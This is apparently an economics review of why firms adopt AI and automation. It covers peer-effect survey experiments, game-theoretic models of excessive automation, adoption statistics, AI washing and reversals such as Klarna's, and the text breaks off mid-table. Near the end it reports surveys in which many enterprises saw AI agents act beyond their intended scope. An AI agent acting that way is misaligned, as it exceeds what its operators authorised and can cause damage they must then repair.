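In Italy, both sides of the slope measure how common adoption is, so one firm's response can become part of what the next firm observes. The euro-area slope of 0.57 relates the share of rivals that invest in AI to the size of a firm's AI budget. A firm that raises AI from 8 to 10 percent of its investment already invested in AI, so its response does not change the share its rivals observe. The multiplier formula, which would give 2.3, therefore should not be applied to the euro-area slope.

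The different units also help explain why the two studies' AI results differ. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI, and the euro-area firms said how much they would spend on it. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned any AI investment, they also found no statistically significant effect. News about rivals may mostly lead firms that have already chosen AI to spend more on it.

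A further comparison in the euro-area data supports this. Among firms that already used AI, each point by which a firm had underestimated domestic rivals raised its planned AI share by 0.175 points. Among firms that did not use AI, and so could still become forced adopters, the increase was 0.022 points, indistinguishable from zero. But the domestic figure also hardly changed these firms' forecasts, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they became convinced that their rivals were ahead.

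### Fear of rivals or learning from them

A positive slope could come from either the competition or the learning channel. Both studies tried to separate the two by comparing markets with different levels of concentration, meaning how much a few firms dominated sales, because fear of rivals should matter more where many firms compete.

The table shows the slopes for different kinds of firm. The Italian and euro-area numbers are in different units, so they can be compared only within a row.

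| Comparison | Firms likely to face more competition | Firms likely to face less competition |
|---|---|---|
| Italy: less or more concentrated market | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Italy: low or high profit margin | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Italy: small or large market share | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Euro area: less or more concentrated market | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Euro area: annual sales below or above €2 million | 0.84 | 0.43 |

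The Italian results by concentration and profit margin favour learning, and those by market share favour competition, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, because firms in concentrated markets and firms with high margins also responded.

The euro-area results favour competition in both rows, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic rivals, the information raised planned AI spending by nearly the same amount in the less concentrated markets (0.144 points) as in the more concentrated ones (0.135 points). The slope is this effect divided by the change in forecasts, so it is larger in the less concentrated markets because forecasts there changed by only 0.171 points, compared with 0.331 in the others. Baumann and colleagues warn that the estimate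 for the less concentrated markets may be unreliable because the change in forecasts was small and imprecisely measured.

The contrast between domestic and foreign rivals does not settle the question either. It fits the competition explanation, since a small builder in Vienna competes with other Austrian builders and not with French ones. But Austrian builders also work under the same rules and in the same language, so their choices are better evidence of whether AI would suit the firm. If competition were the main reason, we might expect firms that export a lot to respond to foreign rivals. Their estimated response was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, although Germany, France and Italy are not necessarily where they export.

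### Prices and adoption in Germany

A German experiment used a more direct way to separate the two channels, giving some firms information about the technology and others information about their rivals. In registering the study, *Firms' AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2024) wrote that one group would learn about research showing large productivity gains from generative AI, and another would learn how many firms in their own industry used AI.

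Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that firms became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity after the treatments. Among firms that learned about adoption in their industry, those already using AI cut their prices, while those not using it became more optimistic about their own business.

The price cuts are a sign of competition. A firm with AI that discovers its lead is smaller than it thought has reason to charge less, and its lower prices take customers from firms without AI. The non-adopters' optimism is harder to explain by fear of losing customers, which should have made them more pessimistic. They may have learned that AI would be useful to them too.

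Menkhoff also followed the firms over time and found that the information made AI adoption more likely a year later where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. Only this experiment has results on what firms later did. Those results make the plans reported in the other studies more believable, but the effect appeared in a subset of firms. It shows that information about AI can lead to adoption, but not that news about rivals was the cause.

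### Ethiopian firms that did not follow

Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and Management Upgrading*, studied about 1,000 firms in and around Addis Ababa. They grouped firms similar in size, age, sector and location, gave three firms in each group a marketing course of five and a half hours of video lectures, and then asked others what they would pay for it. In 2022, before asking, they told some of these firms that up to three close competitors had received the course.

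The researchers gave firms a reason to answer carefully. Each firm named the highest price it would pay for the course, and the researchers then drew a price at random. The firm could buy the course, at the drawn price, only if that price was no higher than the one it had named. A firm that named too low a price risked missing a course it wanted, and one that named too high a price risked overpaying.

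Uninformed firms offered an average of 257 birr, or about $5. Informed firms offered 10 birr less, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about a third. The 2022 message may have been too weak, because it did not make firms more likely to expect better marketing from their competitors. But two later versions made firms feel more competition without raising what they would pay. One described the course as widely available to nearby firms, and the other reported a government proposal to let foreign companies import and sell goods in Ethiopia.

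The managers' explanations suggest why. About 55 percent were not worried about competition, and 45 percent expected their own profit to rise when a competitor received training. Most thought a better-run competitor would offer different products, expand the market or give them something to copy. A firm that expects to benefit from its rivals' improvement without paying for its own has less reason to adopt when they do, which makes the decisions strategic substitutes.

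These results show that firms do not automatically follow their rivals. They do not contradict the Italian results, because a $5 marketing course in Addis Ababa is a very different purchase from a robot in Italy. The 2022 firms could also end up having to pay, while an Italian manager could answer a question about robots without spending anything.

### Hospital records

Lin found complementarity in American hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records, which agrees with the Italian result for robots and concerns actual adoption instead of plans. Lin also modeled competition between hospitals over several years, because a simpler model leaves out strategic timing. For example, a hospital might adopt early to influence what its rivals do next, or wait to see which system they choose.

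If a hospital gains from choosing the dominant local vendor, it has a reason to follow its rivals other than fear or learning, and their adoption may leave it better off. So although most kinds of forced adoption require a positive slope, a positive slope alone does not show that firms are worse off.

### Plans, first answers and reluctance

The Italian and euro-area results measure firms' plans, which firms can report without acting on them. In Italy, 38 percent of uninformed firms planned to use robots by 2027, although only 23 percent used them in 2025 and their use had been growing slowly. Some of those plans will probably not be carried out. Firms may also have reported higher plans because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely, since it should have affected AI plans as well as robot plans.

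Some Italian firms also changed their first answers. About 95 percent of the Italian firms filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer, so they could read the figure and go back and correct their guess. Fewer than one in ten informed firms gave exactly the figure they had received, but that was enough to make the group look as if it had known more beforehand than it did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced every firm's guess with a prediction from its size, sector, current technology and other characteristics, estimated from the uninformed firms. These predictions are rough, which makes the slope less precise. The 6.7-point rise in robot plans is unaffected because it does not depend on the first answers. The euro-area survey relied mainly on telephone interviews, and the two groups' first answers there were almost identical.

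There is still little evidence of whether the plans turned into purchases. The Italian study planned to ask some firms about their adoption again a year later, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*. Cullen and colleagues hope to use customs and tax records to see whether informed firms bought from companies that sell robots, but their February 2026 revision contains only the 2025 answers. The euro-area firms' plans run to late 2026, so their results will take longer.

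Both teams recommend that governments tell firms how many of their rivals have adopted, as a cheap way to speed up the spread of new technology. Whether that would help the firms depends on why they respond. If they are learning from their rivals, better information leads to better decisions, but if they are afraid of falling behind, it could fuel an arms race that leaves them all worse off.

The experiments also provide almost no evidence on preference costs. Euro-area firms with little or no AI use chose their main obstacles from a list that included cost, lack of skills, distrust of AI's output, and concerns about privacy or ethics, but not harm to the firm's workers. The closest evidence in the study is a comparison of countries, in which the slope was 0.32 where union membership was high and 0.84 where it was low. This would be consistent with organised workers making it harder for firms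 to follow their rivals, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and these countries differ in many other ways.

A small change to the experimental design would test for forced adoption much more directly. Before giving managers any figures, researchers could ask whether they would prefer that nobody in their industry adopted the technology. If those who said yes still planned to adopt more after learning that their rivals were ahead, and later bought the machines, they would be acting against their stated preference.

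## A model in which competing firms automate too much

The experiments measured how firms react to news about their rivals. In theory, firms can also automate more than is good for them without reacting to each other at all. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas), this happens because when a firm lays off workers, its competitors bear most of the lost sales. The owners care only about profit, so they are acting against their joint interest, not a moral preference. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that any actual industry automates too much.

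### The assumptions

The model covers one industry over one period and assumes the following:

- AI can do any task as well as a person for less money. Fitting it into the firm's work costs extra, and this integration cost rises as the firm moves from easy tasks to hard ones.
- Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's own products.
- Displaced workers recover only part of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits.
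- Several identical firms charge the same price and divide the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates saves money but wins no customers.
- Profits and payments to AI suppliers do not come back to the industry as spending.

### Ten firms

Suppose each of ten firms can save 100 by automating one step of its work, and each firm's layoffs remove 300 from the industry's sales. The ten firms share this loss equally, so each loses 30 for every firm that automates. The table shows how one firm's profit changes.

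| | The other nine hold back | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −270 |
| The firm automates | +70 | −200 |

Each firm gains 70 by automating, whatever the others do, so all ten automate and each ends up losing 200. This is a prisoner's dilemma, not forced adoption. An owner who would give up 80 to avoid automating would not automate, whether or not the others did.

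The number of firms determines how much of the damage each firm bears. With two firms, each would lose 150 from its own layoffs to save 100, so neither would automate. With three, a firm would break even, and with four or more, all would automate.

The industry loses three times what a firm saves only if AI is not much cheaper than the workers it replaces. A firm that replaces workers paid 400 with AI costing 300 saves 100, but the industry loses 300 in sales if those workers spent three-quarters of their pay there and find no other income. If the AI cost 50, the firm would save 350, and all ten firms would each gain 50 after the lost sales if they all automated, though the workers would still lose their pay.

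### How competition widens the gap

With rising integration costs, firms automate some tasks and not others. Let *g* be the saving on a task before integration costs, *d* the sales the industry loses when a firm automates it, *k* the integration cost of the hardest task, and *N* the number of firms. Each firm automates the share

(*g* − *d*/*N*) / *k*

of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

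(*g* − *d*) / *k*

The gap is *d*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss itself, and grows with the number of firms. (The formulas apply when both shares lie between 0 and 1.)

Suppose a task costs 100 when a person does it and 30 when AI does, so *g* is 70. Workers spend half their pay in the industry and recover 30 percent of any pay they lose, so *d* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Integration costs rise steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. The paper uses these proportions for illustration, and the results below are calculated from them.

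| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's extra profit, per 100 of original payroll | Workers' income, per 100 of original payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 76 |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6 | 63 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 55 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.1 | 51 |

A hundred competing firms automate twice as many tasks as they would if they could act together, and the excess eliminates almost all of their gain from automating. They are still no worse off than if nobody had automated, so the ten-firm example, where every firm loses heavily, is an extreme case even within the model.

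### Remedies that do not close the gap

Wages might fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which would make automation less attractive. If they fall from 100 to 60 in the seven-firm case, the saving per task drops to 30 and the industry's loss to 21. Each firm then automates 27 percent of its tasks, when 9 percent would be best for the group. The gap between these rates disappears only if wages fall all the way to the cost of AI, which leaves workers little better off than if they had been replaced.

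Free entry does not prevent excessive automation either. Falling profits may drive some firms out, but each remaining firm still bears only a fraction of the damage it causes. In one exception, a market may stay small and keep its workers because one more firm would lead every firm to automate, making entry unprofitable.

Profit sharing returns some money to workers, who spend part of it in the industry. No firm shares profits voluntarily, because for each dollar it gives up, it recovers only its own small share of what workers then spend. Even a law that gave workers all the profits would reduce automation in the seven-firm case only from 65 to about 61 percent, while the best level is 35 percent. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would change how much firms earn, but not whether automating one more task is profitable.

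An agreement among firms fails because members gain by breaking it. Suppose four of the ten firms in the first example promise to hold back. If all four automated, each would save 100 and lose 120 from the four rounds of layoffs, so the agreement is worth 20 to each member. But each member gains 70 by breaking its promise. Firms also cannot easily observe how much their rivals have automated, and punishing a firm that has already reorganised does not undo its layoffs.

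### Why a tax works

The right tax on each automated task is *d*(1 − 1/*N*), which charges a firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals. In the ten-firm example this is 270, which turns a gain of 70 from automating alone into a loss of 200. In the seven-firm case it is 30, and each firm then automates 35 percent of its tasks. If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal payments, regardless of how much each automates, firms earn as much as they would by acting together. It could instead spend the money on retraining, which would help workers recover more income and so reduce the tax needed later.

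The government would have to measure each firm's automation, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and a tax in one country could push the work abroad. The right tax rate would be higher if AI improved a firm's output, because a firm could then take customers from its rivals by automating, but those gains cancel out once all of them have done it.

If AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximises the firms' combined profit, a tax on automation can't raise that profit. Workers would still have lost their wages, and for that case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

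### How much demand disappears

The assumption that workers spend half of their pay in their own industry is hard to defend for most industries. Suppose an industry accounts for 2 percent of consumer spending and its workers spend their money as everyone else does. The loss per task in the seven-firm case then falls from 35 to 1.4, so the firms have almost no joint reason to limit automation, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 1.

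The rest of the lost spending hurts other industries, so firms across the whole economy could still automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-industry model therefore understates the problem. But if we count the whole economy, we must also include what happens to the money firms save. Owners gain 70 from automating each of the easiest tasks. If they spent half of that, as workers do with their pay, they would replace all 35 of the lost sales.

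One objection is that production generates income that must go to someone, who will probably spend it. MacDonell made this objection in a Finviz article about a similar scenario from Citrini Research, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that rich owners save more and buy different things, and that firms serving ordinary households cannot quickly switch to selling luxuries.

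Extra saving should push interest rates down until other people borrow and spend the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if this works smoothly, demand moves elsewhere and there is no case for a corrective tax. They argue that this adjustment may fail if interest rates are already near zero or if displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings. MacDonell said that US interest rates were far from zero and that the Federal Reserve had room to cut them.

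The second condition is more plausible, but it is not enough to answer the question. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) modelled households that cannot fully insure themselves against their skills losing value. Automation lowers long-run consumption if it makes retraining harder, wears out existing equipment sooner and its profits go to few people. It raises consumption if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data put the current economy near the boundary between these two outcomes.

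### How quickly workers find other income

In the seven-firm case, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 4 if displaced workers recovered 90 percent of their lost pay instead of 30 percent. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to each firm's rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely and cite older research showing that displaced workers suffer large, lasting earnings losses.

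Commentators disagree about whether that history is a good guide to AI. Fortune (2026) contrasted the venture capital firm a16z, which rejects predictions of a collapse in jobs, with the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks artificial general intelligence would not be "another Industrial Revolution". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, models an economy in which displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the modest scenario. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economy still grows by 15 percent a year, so mass displacement need not shrink total output.

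### Whether lower prices bring customers back

In the layoff model, lower prices cannot restore revenue because customers spend a fixed amount on the industry's goods whatever the price. In practice, a 10 percent price cut might lead them to buy 20 percent more, which would raise the industry's revenue by 8 percent. Customers who buy no more would have money left to spend elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out the gain from cheaper goods.

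But that spending may not create many jobs. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) points to research on land rents and uneven growth in which higher productivity shifts spending towards things whose supply cannot easily expand. If households spend their savings competing for the same houses, landlords gain more than job seekers. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), displaced workers' real wages can also fall when AI is cheap, or when AI suppliers with market power later raise their prices.

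### When firms would keep their workers if others did

Banerjee and Wang's model also links wages to sales. It covers law offices, design studios and similar businesses in one region, all of which already use AI. Each business chooses between a salaried team working with AI and a largely automated service. The team is a fixed cost, but clients pay more for its work. Automating saves the salaries, but a larger share of the revenue from each sale goes to an AI supplier outside the region.

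Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees and pays $100 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 40 cents and pays no salaries. Each firm sells $270 if all the others keep their teams, but $220 if the others automate, because their former staff spend less locally.

| The firm's profit | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | 116 | 76 |
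| The firm automates | 108 | 88 |

This is an assurance game because it is stable for every firm to keep its team and also stable for every firm to automate. A firm keeps its team if it expects more than 60 percent of the others to keep theirs, so assurances can work here, unlike in the layoff model. A firm that automates because the others have, and earns 88 instead of 116, fits the definition of forced adoption, except that the pressure comes from other local employers, which need not be its competitors.

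The better outcome is fragile. The threshold here is above half, so the model predicts that all firms end up automating when they can reorganise very often and random shocks affect their profits. A small improvement in AI can also remove the better outcome. If an automated firm kept 44 cents of each dollar instead of 40, it would earn about 119 by automating alone, more than the 116 from keeping its team. Every firm would then automate and earn about 97. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the layoff model, so assurances would no longer help.

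Faster re-employment has the opposite effect. In the original example, if displaced workers quickly replaced more than 60 percent of their earnings and spent that income locally, sales would be high enough for one firm to rebuild its team even if no others did, so universal automation would no longer be stable.

An automation tax has to stay in place as long as each firm gains by automating. Banerjee and Wang instead propose a temporary transfer, which works like the credits that Chinese carmakers with too few electric vehicles must buy from those with a surplus. When half of the firms in the example have automated, each automated firm would pay 15 and each firm with a team would receive 15. Rebuilding teams costs money, so if few teams are left, it may be better to let automation continue.

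### What would count as evidence

Neither model shows that firms are automating too much now. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say theirs identifies a weakness in the economy, not a crisis under way, and that layoffs have not reached the scale a crisis would require. In November 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs still expected the wave, but later.

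They suggest looking for profits that fall while firms lay off many workers, especially in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support. Falling profits alone would be weak evidence, because firms that automate and then undercut one another's prices can also lower their profits even if demand holds up. A better test would be whether firms, including those that have not automated, lose more sales where more of their customers have lost jobs to AI.

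## AI agents in ordinary companies

An AI agent uses software tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. In customer service, for example, it might read a complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. By late 2026 AI was common in large companies and many were introducing agents, but few firms, large or small, had built AI deeply into their work. Competitive pressure leads some companies to exaggerate their use of AI, which may in turn put pressure on others. The evidence so far does not show that firms without AI are losing sales, or that many firms deployed agents against their own wishes.

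### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a tenth to more than two-thirds, mostly because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share saying yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7 percent over the six latest surveys, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Longer comparisons are unreliable because the question has changed. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence"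 instead.

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes much of the gap to firm size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about a quarter of workers. Suppose one firm has 155 employees and nine others have 5 each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 78 percent of workers are at a firm that has. In late 2025 the corresponding American figures were 18 and 78 percent. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI, which would inflate adoption rates in surveys of executives.

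Payment records avoid that problem, but they cover only some businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that it describes Ramp's customers, not businesses in general.

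Two official sources for Europe differ even more. Eurostat estimated that about 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, about 70 percent of firms in the European Central Bank's surveys of about 6,000 euro-area firms that year reported some use, but only 7 percent called their use significant.

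| What was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 41% |
| Ramp's US customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 56% |
| Euro-area firms with any use of AI | 2025 | 70% |
| Euro-area firms with significant use | 2025 | 7% |

The largest American companies show the same difference between some use and deep use. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score the passages about AI in companies' annual reports from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and 10 percent scored 4, the score for companies that were using AI in production and expected a financial return. Only 5 percent scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Technology companies made up about two-thirds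 of the firms with deep integration.

Firms that already have AI are using it much more. In *How Organizations Use AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated for customers. The amount of text grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at firms that were already customers in June 2025. Growth sped up in early 2026 at both old and new customers. A shared shock such as better models is a more natural explanation for this than firms reacting to one another, which we would expect to produce more staggered timing.

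Most firms report no effect on jobs so far. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment in the past six months and 2.3 percent said it had increased it (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Using the same survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) found that 66 percent of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted responded, so the figures are less certain than the 117,000 responses suggest.

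### How far firms let agents act

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. No more than 12 percent reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

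OpenAI's records show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work. Fewer than 1 percent of individual users had used it in the previous four weeks. Use was broader in organisations, and Codex produced more than 99 percent of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated with the two products. Chatterji and colleagues found that ordinary chat accounted for nearly all of the growth at corporate customers up to March 2026. A firm can therefore buy access to an agent without relying on it much.

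Evidence on companies that go further and let agents act without approval comes mostly from firms that sell advice or software for controlling AI. The accounting and consulting firm EY worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 percent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6 percent could monitor most or all of their agents and recover from the agents' mistakes. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that over half of the 3,600 decision-makers in another survey said their AI could act on its own.

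These answers probably overstate how much freedom agents have. A manager may say that an agent approves decisions when it only approves routine invoices below a limit and a person reviews the rest. The surveys are better evidence that many firms have given agents some authority than they are of how much authority those agents have.

### What firms say drives them

In the ECB's surveys, firms most often said they used AI to improve business processes. Cutting staff costs and supporting innovation came second. None of these reasons rules out pressure from rivals. A firm may need to cut costs, for example, only because a competitor cut its prices.

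Companies are more explicit about rivals in their reports to investors. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, cites a review of such reports in which companies warned that they could lose market share if they delayed adopting AI. Ju also cites a 2018 study by Bughin and Seong, who concluded that pressure from competitors was the largest influence on whether firms adopted AI. But companies list risks in annual reports partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of why managers buy AI. The 2018 study predates the generative AI that most firms now use.

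Managers' stated reasons for using AI may be a poor guide. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which early adopters' stated reasons did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

The characteristics of adopters suggest that a firm's ability to use AI affects adoption more than pressure from competitors does. The median public company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, against a median of 424 for those without it, and adopters had also spent more per employee on research and organisation in earlier years. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, found that size, digital infrastructure and educated staff predicted adoption among Danish firms, while productivity explained little. Large firms were also the first to buy robots, but the main fixed cost of AI seems to be reorganising the work.

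None of this rules out that firms respond to their rivals. The best evidence that they do is still the survey experiments described earlier, in which euro-area firms planned to spend more on AI after learning how many competitors had invested in it.

### Overstating the use of AI

A company can also respond to its rivals by talking about AI instead of using it. Regulators call this AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI.

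Ju measured AI washing by ranking American public companies against their peers in two ways and dividing each ranking into ten groups. The first ranking is by how much companies discuss AI investments they have already made, in annual reports or calls with investors. The second is by the share of their employees with AI skills, according to LinkedIn profiles. A company's score is its group in the first ranking minus its group in the second. A company in the tenth group for talk and the fourth for staff scores 6, which suggests AI washing. A negative score suggests that the company understates its investment, perhaps to hide it from competitors.

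Ju measured the technological pressure on each company by adding up its rivals' research spending over five years, giving more weight to rivals with similar products, and dividing the total by the company's own research spending. When this pressure was one standard deviation higher, the score was 0.78 higher, or about 15 percent of the score's standard deviation. Companies under more pressure also invested more in AI, but their talk increased by more than their investment.

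A company that cuts its own research would raise its measured pressure even if its rivals did nothing. Ju therefore used research tax credits in other states as an instrument, since they encourage rivals to do more research without directly affecting the company, and the result held. A later version of *Caught up in the AI rat race* also reports that the effect disappears where disclosing technology would give away valuable secrets, and that companies overstating their AI raised more capital but ran less efficiently than those reporting it accurately.

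The measure fits the AI of the 2010s better than today's agents. A company that built its own models needed AI specialists, but one that subscribes to an agent may need hardly any. Ju's method could count such a company as overstating its use of AI even if it described its agents accurately. Rivals' research spending also covers all technology, not just AI, so the results concern technological competition in general, and AI is one way of responding to it.

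These findings also raise a doubt about the S&P 500 figures. Yu and colleagues chose annual reports because the law forbids materially false statements in them, which should filter out hype. But a company can heavily emphasise a small AI project without saying anything false, and Ju found overstatement in annual reports too.

### How a claim can create pressure

A firm reacts to what it believes its rivals have done, so an exaggerated claim could push it to adopt. In the first worked example, where the owner dislikes layoffs, adopting pays only if more than half of the firm's rivals have adopted. If 40 percent have adopted and another 15 percent falsely say they have, a firm that believes them all would think 55 percent had adopted, and could adopt even though it wouldn't pay.

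| | Staying out | Adopting |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm expects, believing that 55% have adopted | 78 | 78.5 |
| What it would get, with 40% having adopted | 84 | 83 |

The firm adopts by mistake. If enough others make the same mistake, adoption passes 50 percent and adopting becomes the right choice. The rivals whose exaggerated claims started this may then have to adopt as well, and every firm ends up earning 65 instead of 100.

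Nobody has shown this happening with AI. In the survey experiments, firms usually guessed too low, not too high, but the researchers compared their guesses with what other firms had reported. If executives overstate their use in surveys, as Allen suspects some do, part of the apparent underestimate could be justified scepticism, and telling firms the survey figure would spread the exaggeration.

### Whether holding back has cost sales

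If competition were forcing firms to adopt AI, firms without it should be losing business. Rice and Guerrini (2026) tested something close to this in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, using calls between listed companies and investors from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies that never met this criterion but were in the same broad sector and had similar size, growth and profits beforehand.

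The table shows how much faster adopters grew than their matched non-adopters, in percentage points a year.

| | Before ChatGPT (until late 2022) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Early adopters grew more slowly than non-adopters, probably because AI took time and money to introduce. Since ChatGPT's release, the difference in revenue growth has been too small to distinguish from zero, though the data are also consistent with adopters growing up to 2.4 percentage points a year faster. If adopters had been taking many customers from non-adopters in the same sector, the gap should have been clear. So far, adopters' main gain seems to be needing slightly fewer new staff.

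Rice and Guerrini warn that mentioning AI is not the same as adopting it. Some firms counted as non-adopters probably used AI without telling investors, which would make any real difference look smaller. The data also end in 2025, before agents were common, so a penalty for holding back could have appeared since.

In the ECB's surveys, firms with significant AI use expected to raise their selling prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. This hints that they were not planning to win customers by undercutting rivals, although they might still win them with a better product.

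### Worries, delays and reversals

Many firms deployed agents before they were satisfied with their safeguards. Pogorelec reports that 87 percent of the decision-makers surveyed said their AI controls needed to work better. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65 percent of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EY found that 99 percent of the organisations it surveyed had dealt with at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year.

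We would see this if competition had overridden managers' worries, but also if managers had judged the risk worth taking or had not thought about it until something went wrong. A problem with an agent is not evidence of haste either, since careful firms also have accidents.

Worries about the law, ethics and privacy seem to be holding firms back less than they did. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's surveys to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Over time, these worries became less closely associated with low adoption, while lack of expertise, unsuitable data and incompatible systems became more so. The preference cost in the decision rule may therefore be shrinking. This could be because rivals' adoption makes a firm's scruples seem less important, because the law has become clearer, or because vendors have improved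 their products. Cette and colleagues also found less adoption where strict rules on dismissal apply to industries with high staff turnover, which suggests that employment law still slows it.

Companies' own procedures also slow AI adoption. In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives, 75 percent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). Family-owned firms in the ECB's surveys more often used AI little or not at all, which fits the Italian evidence on automation patents. But these firms are also usually smaller, so their lower use may not reflect a wish to protect jobs.

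There are some signs that firms are pulling back. In July 2026, 75 percent of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the figure was 56 percent in August. The 19-point fall may be due as much to a change in who answered as to firms changing their minds.

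The best-known reversal was at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system for calls. It reversed the cuts in August 2025, after the finance workers' union had challenged them, and admitted that it still needed the staff.

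Neither company said that competitors had pushed it into automating, and Klarna had promoted itself as a leader in AI. Both companies reversed course because the technology worked less well than managers expected. They would have found it harder to give up a technology that worked well, even one they had not wanted.

### What is different about agents

Agents differ from the earlier technologies in several ways that affect how much pressure a firm faces.

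| | Industrial robots | ERP software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | High for each machine | About $15 million on average in 1999 | A subscription, or a charge for each use |
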